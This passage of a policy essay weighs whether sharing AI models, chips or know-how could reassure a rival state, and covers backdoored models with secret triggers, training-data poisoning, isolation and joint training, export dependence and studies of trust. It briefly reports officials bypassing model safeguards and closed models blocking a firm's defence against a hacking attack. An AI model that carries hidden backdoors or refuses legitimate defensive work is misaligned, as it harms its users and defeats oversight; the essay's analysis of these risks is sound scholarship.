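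MacCarthy suggests that authorised auditors test all models, Chinese and American, against standards set by a neutral technical body. That could help with ordinary flaws, and it would keep each government from being the only judge of the other's products. But a neutral auditor would have no better chance of guessing a secret trigger. Politics can hold up even ordinary testing. A former American diplomat wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then languished inside the government.

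### Farewell and Merlin

No government is known to have given a rival a sabotaged AI model, but the United States has passed doctored technology to its rivals at least twice. In 1981 France told the Americans about Vladimir Vetrov, a source code-named Farewell in the part of the KGB that acquired Western technology. His documents showed what the Soviet Union was trying to obtain, and Gus Weiss of the National Security Council staff proposed letting the Soviets obtain altered versions of some of it. Weiss wrote in the CIA's journal in 1996 that faulty chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

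The most famous story about the operation is doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article doesn't mention an explosion. A former KGB officer from the region remembered only a small accident that year and blamed it on poor construction.

In Operation Merlin, the CIA sent a Russian nuclear engineer to Vienna in 2000 to leave Iranian officials the plans for part of a nuclear weapon's firing mechanism. The CIA had put errors in the plans so that Iran would waste years on them. The journalist James Risen reported in *State of War* (2006) that the engineer had noticed a flaw and hinted at it in an accompanying letter. If so, Iran may have learned more from the sound parts of the plans than it lost through the errors. At the trial of a former CIA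 officer, whom a jury convicted of leaking the details, American prosecutors later disputed Risen's account of the operation as bungled.

A government that knows this history has good reason to inspect what it receives from Washington. But in both operations the United States hid its role. The Soviets thought they were evading Western controls, and the Iranians thought they were dealing with a Russian who wanted money. So a state that steals a model instead of accepting one is still exposed to sabotage.

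An open transfer differs because everyone knows the model came from the leader. If the recipient found a backdoor, it could publish the evidence, and no one would trust the leader's next offer. The leader also can't take the weights back, so detection methods invented later could expose the backdoor for as long as the model was in use. This makes sabotage riskier for a leader that expects to need other states' trust for years. It deters a leader much less if that leader expects to achieve hegemony before the recipient finds the backdoor, which is the power-shift problem again.

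### A better model kept secret

Even if the recipient could satisfy itself that the model is clean, it still wouldn't know whether the leader has a better one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, reach this problem by considering how the two countries could stop racing. They reject disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its benefits for medicine, science and the economy, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals.

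Sharing seems more promising to them because copying a model doesn't deprive the owner of it. If each country always gave the other its best model, neither could get ahead for long. But they argue that a promise to do this isn't credible, since either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

They describe sharing as "effectively free", which is true of copying the model. But sharing a model is evidence of restraint only if it greatly reduces the leader's chance of dominance, and sharing an inferior model would barely reduce it.

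Testing the shared model doesn't reveal how good the leader's secret model is. If the recipient relies on public tests, it may not even learn how the shared model compares with those the leader sells openly. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on a well-known public test of software engineering, close to the 81 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A recipient would need good private tests of its own to avoid mistaking a mediocre model for one near the frontier.

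### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments instead set up a joint laboratory and make it the best in the world. It would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and produce two versions, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

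After a single gift, the leader can soon rebuild its lead. The proposed joint laboratory would address that one weakness, because both countries would receive each new model unless one of them broke the arrangement. Chinese engineers who had helped train a model would also know much more about what was in it.

But the joint laboratory reassures its members only as long as it stays ahead, and either country could run a secret project that takes the laboratory's latest model, improves it a little and keeps the result. Goldstein and Salib propose to prevent this by concentrating so much talent and computing power in the joint laboratory that nobody else could keep up. However, the United States has several leading developers, and if one of them merged with a Chinese company, the others could still build a better model.

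To make the joint laboratory clearly the best, Washington would have to absorb or restrain the other American companies, and then show Beijing that it had. Showing this would require the same kind of inspection that would have made a simple promise to share credible. The laboratory would make cheating harder, because a secret project would lack the best people and most of the chips, but it wouldn't remove the need for inspection. The host country could also seize the computers in a crisis, so the two governments would have to agree on where to put them.

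### Isolated use, joint training and know-how

A recipient that distrusts a model could run it on computers with no outside connection. The model then couldn't send secrets to the leader, and the leader couldn't easily send it a trigger. But the trigger might still arrive in a document the model is given to read, or be a combination of circumstances that occurs by chance. The model's work also has to leave the isolated computers to be useful, and any hidden flaw in a program it wrote would leave too. Isolation works best for tasks whose results the recipient can check independently, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

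Isolation also weakens the signal. Suppose the leader transfers 0.8, but everyone expects the recipient to use the model so cautiously that it reduces the leader's chance of dominance by only 0.4. A hegemony-seeking leader then gets 52 from sharing (60 for its remaining chance of dominance, minus 8 for its other losses) and 50 from refusing, so it shares. If everyone expected the recipient to use the model fully, sharing would give the leader only 12, and it would refuse. Because the recipient's distrust makes sharing worthwhile even for a hegemony-seeking leader, the recipient would be right to draw less reassurance from the offer.

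If the two sides trained the model together, both could supervise the training. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that the hardest to detect of their backdoors require control of the random numbers used in training, and that several parties could generate these numbers together so that none of them controlled the result. Cryptographic proofs could then show that the computers had followed the agreed procedure. But if only the leader understands why the procedure works, the recipient can confirm that the computers followed it and still not know whether it is safe.

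Either side could still poison the training data. Kaneko's result gives the recipient some hope, because a saboteur who can't alter the weights or the random numbers may be able to tamper only with the training examples, and the recipient would have a full copy of those. The recipient would have to find the poisoned documents, perhaps only 250 of them, but it could keep searching after training ended.

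Know-how gives the recipient the most control. If the recipient trains its own model on its own chips with data it has chosen, the leader has little opportunity to plant a trigger. The leader could give bad advice, as the CIA did in Operation Merlin, but the recipient could try each method on a small model first. These trials wouldn't catch every error, because some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. A method that fails wastes time and money but doesn't give the leader hidden control over the model.

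The leader could also withhold its best methods, and the recipient would have trouble noticing what was missing. But much of what the recipient did receive would be easier to test than a finished model.

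## When does an offer of AI look like a bid for dependence?

A model without backdoors can still give its supplier power over its users. Once ministries and companies have built their work around a foreign model, they would struggle without it, and the supplier's government may be able to cut off their access. A rival offered American models or chips therefore has to work out whether the United States is giving up some of its advantage or gaining new leverage.

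### How a customer becomes dependent

Suppose a tax office starts using a foreign AI model that runs on the supplier's computers. In the first year, it could switch to another supplier in a few weeks. Over the next two years, its programmers write software that relies on how this particular model behaves, its staff learn to work with it, and the office moves its records to the supplier's data centres. A local company that might have built an alternative closes because it has no customers. By then, switching would cost the office $30 million, although nobody decided to depend on the supplier.

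If an equally good service costs $10 million a year and the office plans five years ahead, its current supplier can now charge up to $16 million a year before leaving becomes worthwhile. The supplier's government could ask for a political concession instead. It could also have the supplier cut the office off, which would do more than $30 million of damage if taxes went uncollected during the switch.

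Ethiopia had a similar experience with its telephone network. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes how the Chinese company ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in state credit in 2006, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and taken on more than a decade of repayments. It lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

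Dependence can also change a country's politics. Abdelal and Kirshner, building on the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, argued that economic dependence creates groups inside the weaker country whose interests favour the stronger one. One of their cases was Hawaii and the United States (summarised in Kline and Hwang, 2021, *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*). In AI, such a group might be the companies whose products run on the foreign model, which would press their own government to avoid a quarrel with the supplier's government.

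### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) explains how whole networks can give a state this kind of power. Large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. Banks around the world, for instance, arrange transfers through a shared messaging system. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries, even though the network's builders only wanted to make business easier.

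Such a government can make the hub's operators hand over information about what passes through it. It can also make them shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect.

A government needs both authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home to use the hub against other states. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could watch the users of financial messaging and also cut them off. The United States could watch internet users without its allies' help, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand another state's exclusion.

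American AI now looks more like financial messaging than like the internet of 2019. A company that hosts a model can record every question a foreign ministry asks, including those that reveal what the ministry is planning or doesn't know. Export controls also let the US government make the company refuse foreign customers, as it did in June 2026.

Chips that a customer owns are harder to monitor, but the US government has begun to demand more information about who uses them. A rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including those customers' indirect owners. The aim is to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting American chips abroad to train advanced models.

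Other scholars expected interdependence to restrain powerful states. Farrell and Newman cite Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that global networks have several hubs and that the inequalities between them tend to shrink. Nye also thought that states with entangled economies would hesitate to attack each other because they would damage themselves too. This may be right about ordinary AI models, which a customer can get from several countries. But a recipient that relies on the leader's best model has no equal substitute, because the leader is by definition ahead of every other supplier.

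### The American AI exports programme

The US government already promotes its AI abroad. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an exports programme in July 2025, in an executive order that appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI. Groups of companies, called consortia, propose "full-stack" packages with five layers:

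1. hardware and related services, including chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Trump wrote in an executive order that worldwide adoption of American AI would strengthen relations with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance". The order also made it American policy to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Agencies can support AI export packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, said in an International Trade Administration statement that he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values".

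The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) ties the packages closely to American companies. Normally, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. A consortium may use a foreign company's open-weight model, though not one from a country of concern such as China, if an American-controlled company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A customer could then rely on an American company to run a model that is free to download. In exceptional cases, though, a foreign "national champion" may provide the main hardware or the models in a package for its home country.

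Consortia submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term "super intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the selected packages will get faster export reviews. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, will let companies apply for single deals without offering all five layers.

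The AI exports programme may be less strategic than Trump's language suggests. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, not just approve deals companies would have pursued anyway. In September, Sharma still considered American export programmes "closer to paper than practice".

Washington also continues to decide who may buy. The week it named the consortia, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that the chips would end up elsewhere. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can get chips for a Malaysian data centre more easily than a Malaysian company can. Qatar, by contrast, reached an agreement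 later in November that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

The programme is for allies and partners, not China, but Chinese officials would have it in mind if Washington ever made them an offer.

### Selling chips to keep China reliant

American officials have spoken more bluntly about China itself. On 15 July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC why Nvidia could sell its H20 chips to China again. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, quotes him as saying that the United States should sell the Chinese enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips", and said China was getting only the "fourth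 best". According to Quartz, he also said the Chinese should keep using American technology "because they still rely upon it".

Lutnick's description of the sale could hardly have reassured the customer, since he had said that the chips were inferior and that the seller hoped the customer would be unable to stop buying them.

Chinese leaders found the remarks "insulting", according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the *Financial Times*. Beijing told technology companies to halt their H20 orders and pushed harder to replace foreign chips. Talk of addiction was especially unwelcome in China, which Britain had fought over the opium trade in the nineteenth century. TechRadar also linked China's tighter limits on H20 purchases to the interview. The interview's influence is uncertain, because China had been trying to reduce its use of foreign chips for years and was also raising the security concerns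 described earlier.

Some Americans objected to the sale because they thought it would help China too much. Three days after the interview, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei could make. The chairman also reminded him of an earlier statement that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us".

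Lutnick and the chairman could both have been right. The chips could help Chinese developers build better models this year but also take customers from Chinese chipmakers, leaving China with worse chips of its own five years later. For Beijing, the long-term harm might outweigh the immediate help.

Lutnick was speaking to an American audience, however. A restrained government would also have had to defend the sale to critics like the chairman, and an obvious defence is that it would keep China reliant. The interview was therefore weaker evidence of hostile intentions than it sounded. But it shows why a leader would find it hard to reassure a rival with such a sale, since an argument that wins support at home can alarm the customer.

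### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

China could keep the H20s it had bought, but foreign users lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the American directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models anywhere, even inside the United States.

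Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reported that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Stanciuc also described the order as a reversal of the American policy of encouraging other countries to adopt American AI.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 19 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, although Mythos stayed restricted for longer. The department never explained why it had imposed the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

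Most customers could manage without a new model for 19 days, but foreign governments now know that Washington can remove a hosted American model almost at once, from allies as well as rivals, without giving a public reason. A government that wants to run something essential on such a model has to keep an alternative ready, which makes the American service less attractive. The reported security concern may well have been genuine, and a restrained government might have acted on it too, but foreign users could not rule out a worse reason next time.

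Other governments had reason for doubt before June. Sharma points out that in January 2025 Washington introduced a rule limiting the developing world's access to computing power, then dropped it by May. In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) interprets this warning as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

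Dependence can endanger the supplier as well. Kline and Hwang cite Dale Copeland's argument that trade promotes peace as long as states expect it to continue, but gives a state a reason for war if the state expects to become dangerously vulnerable. They also cite Liberman's study of Japanese and German expansion, which found that states dependent on trade had strong reasons to seize resource-rich land if they expected a long war without imports. A rival whose economy ran on American AI might similarly act early if it expected to be cut off in a crisis, so an offer meant to calm the rival could make preventive action more likely.

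### China's free models

Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models. A published model is close to what economists call a public good, because nobody can be shut out of using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Roytburg reports that in July 2026 Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies would not dominate the technology.

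Open models also leave the user in control. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against a hacking attack that summer. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used a Chinese open model instead.

Sharma accepts that a user can keep a downloaded model forever, but thinks dependence comes from what a country needs to use it. Running a large model takes chips, cloud services and trained people, which are expensive even when the weights are free. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud business. Huawei launched an Arabic language model together with a new cloud region in Egypt, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate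 a separate agreement with it.

Users also depend on the supplier for new releases. A country that can't train its own models needs these releases to keep up, and the supplier may stop publishing them. Sharma wrote in September that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Draft controls that China proposed in October exempt technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne. Users could therefore keep the models they had downloaded, but they couldn't be sure of getting newer ones.

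Sharma compares this strategy to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which has been expensive for the United States to remove. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural American networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. No one has publicly confirmed that any state used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. According to Sharma, China gained power by being the supplier everyone had to return to.

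The comparison is weaker for AI models, at least so far. Sharma concedes that a ministry could still retrain its system on an American model within a few months, and that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes only days. Southeast Asia's leading developers have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington had more leverage over Malaysia there than the free model gave Beijing.

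Members of Congress have similar worries about American companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. According to The Record, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

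The chairs expect switching to be much slower than Sharma does. Replacing a single model may take a few months, but a company that has built hundreds of programs around it could need years. The more American companies have already built, the more dependent they are, so the chairs may be describing a future problem more than a present one.

Either way, the free models are poor evidence of Beijing's restraint. Chinese developers are behind the American leaders, so publishing a model barely reduces their chance of dominance, and it gains them customers and influence. Even a Chinese government that hoped to dominate its rivals later would have good reason to allow it.

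### A test for dependence

An offer reassures a recipient more if the leader can't revoke it, it runs on the recipient's own hardware, and it stays useful without updates from the supplier. The table applies these three conditions to the offers discussed so far and to know-how.

| Offer | Can the supplier revoke it? | Where does it run? | What does the recipient still need from the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
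| Hosted access to Fable 5 | Yes, almost at once | The supplier's computers | Everything |
| American full-stack package | Partly, depending on the deal | Depends on who owns the data centre | Support and new models |
| H20 chips | Not after delivery | The recipient's data centres | Software and replacement chips |
| Kimi K3's weights | Not after download | Any computers powerful enough | Newer versions |
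| Know-how | No | The recipient's own computers | Nothing, if it can get chips elsewhere |

An offer can meet one condition and still fail to reassure the recipient. For example, the recipient gains little from owning a copy of an American model's weights if it has to rent American chips to run the model. Know-how is the only offer that can meet all three conditions, and it can do so only if the recipient has another source of chips.

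Kline and Hwang report that in 1976 a Pentagon panel recommended controlling revolutionary technologies instead of finished products, and considered control of design and manufacturing know-how vital to American superiority. A leader that shares know-how is therefore giving up something its own strategists most want to keep.

The earlier example shows how quickly an off switch weakens a signal. Suppose a hegemony-seeking leader can undo a fraction r of a transfer's effect when its opportunity to dominate arrives. After a transfer of size s, its chance of dominance is then 1 − s(1 − r) instead of 1 − s. With the original numbers, a transfer of 0.8 gives this leader a payoff of 12 + 80r, compared with 50 if it refuses to share.

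The leader therefore refuses only if r is below about 0.48. If it can undo half of the transfer's effect, it will share, and the recipient learns nothing from the offer. The limit is 0.1 for a transfer of 0.5 and 0.6 for a complete transfer. With hosted access, r could be close to 1. The hegemony-seeking leader would then get about 92 from sharing, so it would offer access.

Some offers should even make the recipient more suspicious, because a leader that wants dominance has more reason to make them than a restrained one. Suppose the recipient's own developers would reduce the leader's chance of dominance to 70 per cent. Cheap American services drive most of them out of business, and the leader then cuts off the services at the decisive moment, which raises its chance to 90 per cent. A leader that values dominance at 100 gains 20 from this, on top of any revenue, while a restrained leader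 gains only the revenue.

An offer of AI should make the recipient more suspicious if hegemony-seeking leaders are more likely to make it than restrained ones. If 40 per cent of hegemony-seeking leaders and 20 per cent of restrained ones would make such an offer, a recipient that initially saw a 40 per cent chance that the leader was restrained should lower its estimate to 25 per cent. A recipient that kept its own AI industry would have much less to fear, because it could turn to domestic developers if the leader cut it off.

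The leader could also come to depend on its rival. An American company that earned a large share of its income in China would lobby against cutting off its customers there, as Hirschman's theory predicts companies in a weaker state would. The lost income would work like a penalty attached to a pledge of restraint, because the leader would lose it only by breaking off the relationship. That prospect might deter the leader from cutting off access in an ordinary trade dispute, but it would do little to deter a government that expected to dominate the world the following year.

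### Less leverage for the leader

A transfer that passes the test is evidence of restraint because it gives up leverage that a leader seeking hegemony would want to keep. If the United States gave China a model that China could run, modify and eventually replace without American help, the United States could not later pressure China by threatening to cut off service.

But a restrained leader might also want to keep control of a model, to be able to withdraw access if the model turned out to be dangerous or the recipient misused it. Offering hosted access or insisting on an off switch therefore isn't proof of bad intentions.

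Giving up control is also harder to defend at home. A president could tell Congress that hosted access or fourth-best chips keep China dependent on the United States. To defend sharing know-how, the president would have to persuade Congress that the United States was safer with less control over China.

A cautious leader could begin with hosted access and hand over the weights or know-how later. The first stage would let the two governments learn to work together, but the recipient would have little reason to trust the leader more until the second. The recipient would be wise to keep funding its own developers in the meantime, and the leader shouldn't take that as a sign of bad faith.

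## How do people and governments read conciliatory moves by a rival?

The analysis so far has treated the recipient as an ideal reasoner that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Real officials may be slower to trust, or may judge an offer by who made it. Political scientists and psychologists have tested how people, mostly students and ordinary citizens, respond to an opponent's conciliatory moves. There seem to be no experiments yet on how people judge a rival's offer of AI, so the evidence comes from studies of money games, territorial disputes and peace plans.

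### A money game about trust

Yoder and Haynes had 321 volunteers, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money. The computer paired players at random. Each player knew their own type, benign or hostile, and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Players couldn't talk to each other, so the only signal they could send was to cooperate in the first round, which put their own money at risk.

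The payoffs followed the pattern described earlier, scaled so that a player's best outcome in the second round paid $1 and the worst paid nothing. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to double them. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

As Kydd's theory predicts, cooperation was a better sign that a player was benign when more was at stake. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in it were benign. When it was worth twice as much, the figure was nearly 85 per cent. Players' trust also rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes. But high stakes made benign players reluctant to cooperate, so pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes.

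Even then, benign pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. At the best stakes, only a little over 40 per cent of them cooperated in the second round across all levels of initial trust. When each player had a two in three chance of being benign, the best figure was 54 per cent, although the theory predicts that all such pairs will cooperate. When the chance was one in three, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

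Much of the failure came from excessive pessimism. Even when benign players could expect to earn more by cooperating, they defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time. In one of these situations, cooperating earned $0.91 on average and defecting earned $0.65. The players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to the situation.

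The result about stakes supports the argument that a large transfer of AI would be more convincing than a small one. But the players knew the exact payoffs, whereas a government that receives a model can't be sure how much the sender has given up. The experiment also tested no level of trust below one in three, and Beijing may trust Washington less than that. Yoder and Haynes are more confident about the direction of the effects they found than about the size, because officials may reason more carefully than students.

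A leader has less reason to share if it expects its rival not to believe the signal. In the earlier example, a restrained leader loses 8 by transferring 0.8 and hopes to avoid losing 20 to preventive action. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will act anyway, it does no better by sharing than by refusing.

Some scepticism can make an offer more informative, though. A transfer of 0.4 is normally too small to distinguish a restrained leader from a hegemony-seeking one, because the hegemony-seeking leader gets 56 from sharing and 50 from refusing. If the leader expects the rival to act anyway 40 per cent of the time, a hegemony-seeking leader would get only about 41 on average from sharing, so it refuses, while a restrained leader still prefers to share. The rival would then be right to believe the offer, but only because the leader expected scepticism.

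### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used the deal in two survey experiments on the American public. Signalling theorists usually treat a signal's costliness as a property of the signal that every observer can see. Kertzer and colleagues suspected that it depends on the observer, because people readily accept evidence that fits their beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Psychologists call the second habit motivated scepticism.

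The experiments supported this suspicion. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart.

A conciliatory move can narrow or widen disagreement within a rival government, depending on how its officials interpret it. Suppose a dove in that government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the sharing state's leader is restrained, and a hawk thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The leader then makes a transfer that a restrained leader is five times as likely to make as a hegemony-seeking one. If both officials accept that ratio and follow Bayes' rule, the dove's estimate rises to 88 per cent and the hawk's to 56, narrowing the gap from 40 points to 32. If the hawk instead decides that a restrained leader is only 1.25 times as likely to make the transfer, the hawk's estimate rises to just 24 per cent and the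 gap grows to 64 points.

The average belief has risen in both cases, but the average may not matter. If the hawk commands the forces that would carry out a preventive strike, the leader needed to persuade the hawk but persuaded someone else.

A transfer of AI can still affect such a hawk, because it changes what the leader can do. In the earlier example, the rival waits if it puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent or less. After a transfer of 0.5, the sceptical hawk still puts that chance at 38 per cent and wants to attack. A transfer of 0.8 lowers the hawk's estimate to about 15 per cent, even though the hawk's opinion of the leader has hardly changed. But a motivated sceptic would probably also doubt that the leader had given up that much, and then the reassurance would fail.

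The hawk's doubts may also be reasonable. Someone who knows about backdoors and hidden reserves has reason to think that even a leader seeking hegemony might offer a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell motivated scepticism from a different but defensible view of how rivals behave. The Iran deal was also a bitterly partisan issue in the United States, and party loyalty may have contributed to the polarisation. Chinese officials would not have the same party cues, but they would have their own factions and careers to protect.

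### The same plan from the other side

People may also dislike a proposal simply because an adversary made it. The psychologist Lee Ross described this tendency in a 1995 chapter, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

The clearest way to test for reactive devaluation is to change only the stated source of a proposal. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli government peace plan. Those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who knew it was their own government's. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

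The second study also found a difference among Jewish respondents. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, Arab respondents and Jewish hawks both thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks distrusted their own government's offer much as if an opponent had made it. An American president who offered China a frontier model might therefore face similar suspicion in Washington and Beijing.

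A third study examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who they think wrote it. This would matter a lot for AI, because the terms are vague. "Full access to the weights" could mean every model the leader has or only the ones it sells. A friendly reader might assume the first and a suspicious reader the second, so they would disagree about how much was being shared before they considered the leader's motives.

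Nobody seems to have repeated the 2002 studies directly, so it is hard to say how stable the effect is. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* describes a related study in which Israeli Jews read news coverage of a concession their own side had proposed. Their opinion of it changed according to whether they read that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. If people take an opponent's approval as a bad sign, a recipient that publicly welcomed a transfer could make it less popular in the leading country.

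Devaluing an adversary's proposal is sometimes reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, they can reasonably consider who supports it. An enemy's support may be a sign that the proposal favours the enemy. This applies more to an AI model, whose faults may be invisible, than to a peace plan that people can read in full. A Chinese official who valued a model less on learning that it came from Washington could be biased, or could be thinking of Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed deliberately flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran.

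A peace plan might get a fairer hearing if a neutral intermediary presented it as its own. That would not help much with sharing AI capability as a signal, because the recipient has to know that the rival leader chose to share it.

### Strong states and their promises

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to test when people believe a stronger state's promise not to take advantage of them. Respondents imagined that it was 2025 and that China was demanding American recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to act against American interests if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

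The researchers varied two details at random. Military experts told respondents that either China or the United States was stronger in the region. Respondents also learned that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam five years earlier, and had either kept to the agreement or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge the American military presence even if China got the islands.

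Respondents who heard that China was stronger trusted its promise less, by about a fifth of a point. Those who heard that it had kept its agreement with Vietnam trusted the promise more, by about a third of a point, and were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. China's good record didn't make its threats less believable.

Military superiority made China's threats more believable by about 0.4 points, twice as much as it made the promise less believable, so overall it helped China get its way. A leader in AI that wants to reassure its rival gets no such benefit, because its lead makes the rival more convinced that it could do harm and less convinced that it won't. The superiority in this scenario was also only regional, and a rival facing permanent domination would presumably believe promises much less.

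The effect of China's record is more encouraging, because keeping a single agreement for five years was enough to produce it. A leader could try to build such a record with a series of small transfers on agreed terms. But a leader seeking hegemony would also keep small promises until strong enough to break a large one, and respondents to a short survey had little reason to think that far ahead. Cebul and colleagues think officials would pay more attention than the public to what a strong state might do later, citing research that found political elites more patient and better at seeing a situation from an opponent's side. Their results were similar among the respondents who most resembled elites.

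### The penalty for breaking a promise

A pledge of restraint constrains a leader only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested whether foreign observers would. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, the version of China that broke its agreement had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. Takei therefore described the same massive military build-up to all respondents, but told only some of them that it went against the country's earlier commitment to peace.

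The study surveyed 1,515 American adults about either China or Japan. Hearing about the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who thought they would be likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, average belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share of likely believers was not statistically significant.

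A broken promise damages a country's credibility, but observers seem to forgive an ally more readily than a rival. This is a problem for an American pledge on AI, because the states best able to punish Washington for breaking it are its allies, who may also be the most lenient. Takei found that a broken promise had much weaker effects on whether respondents trusted the two countries' governments and citizens or wanted to work with them. The experiment also measured only the penalty for breaking a promise, so it doesn't show that a rival would believe the promise in the first place.

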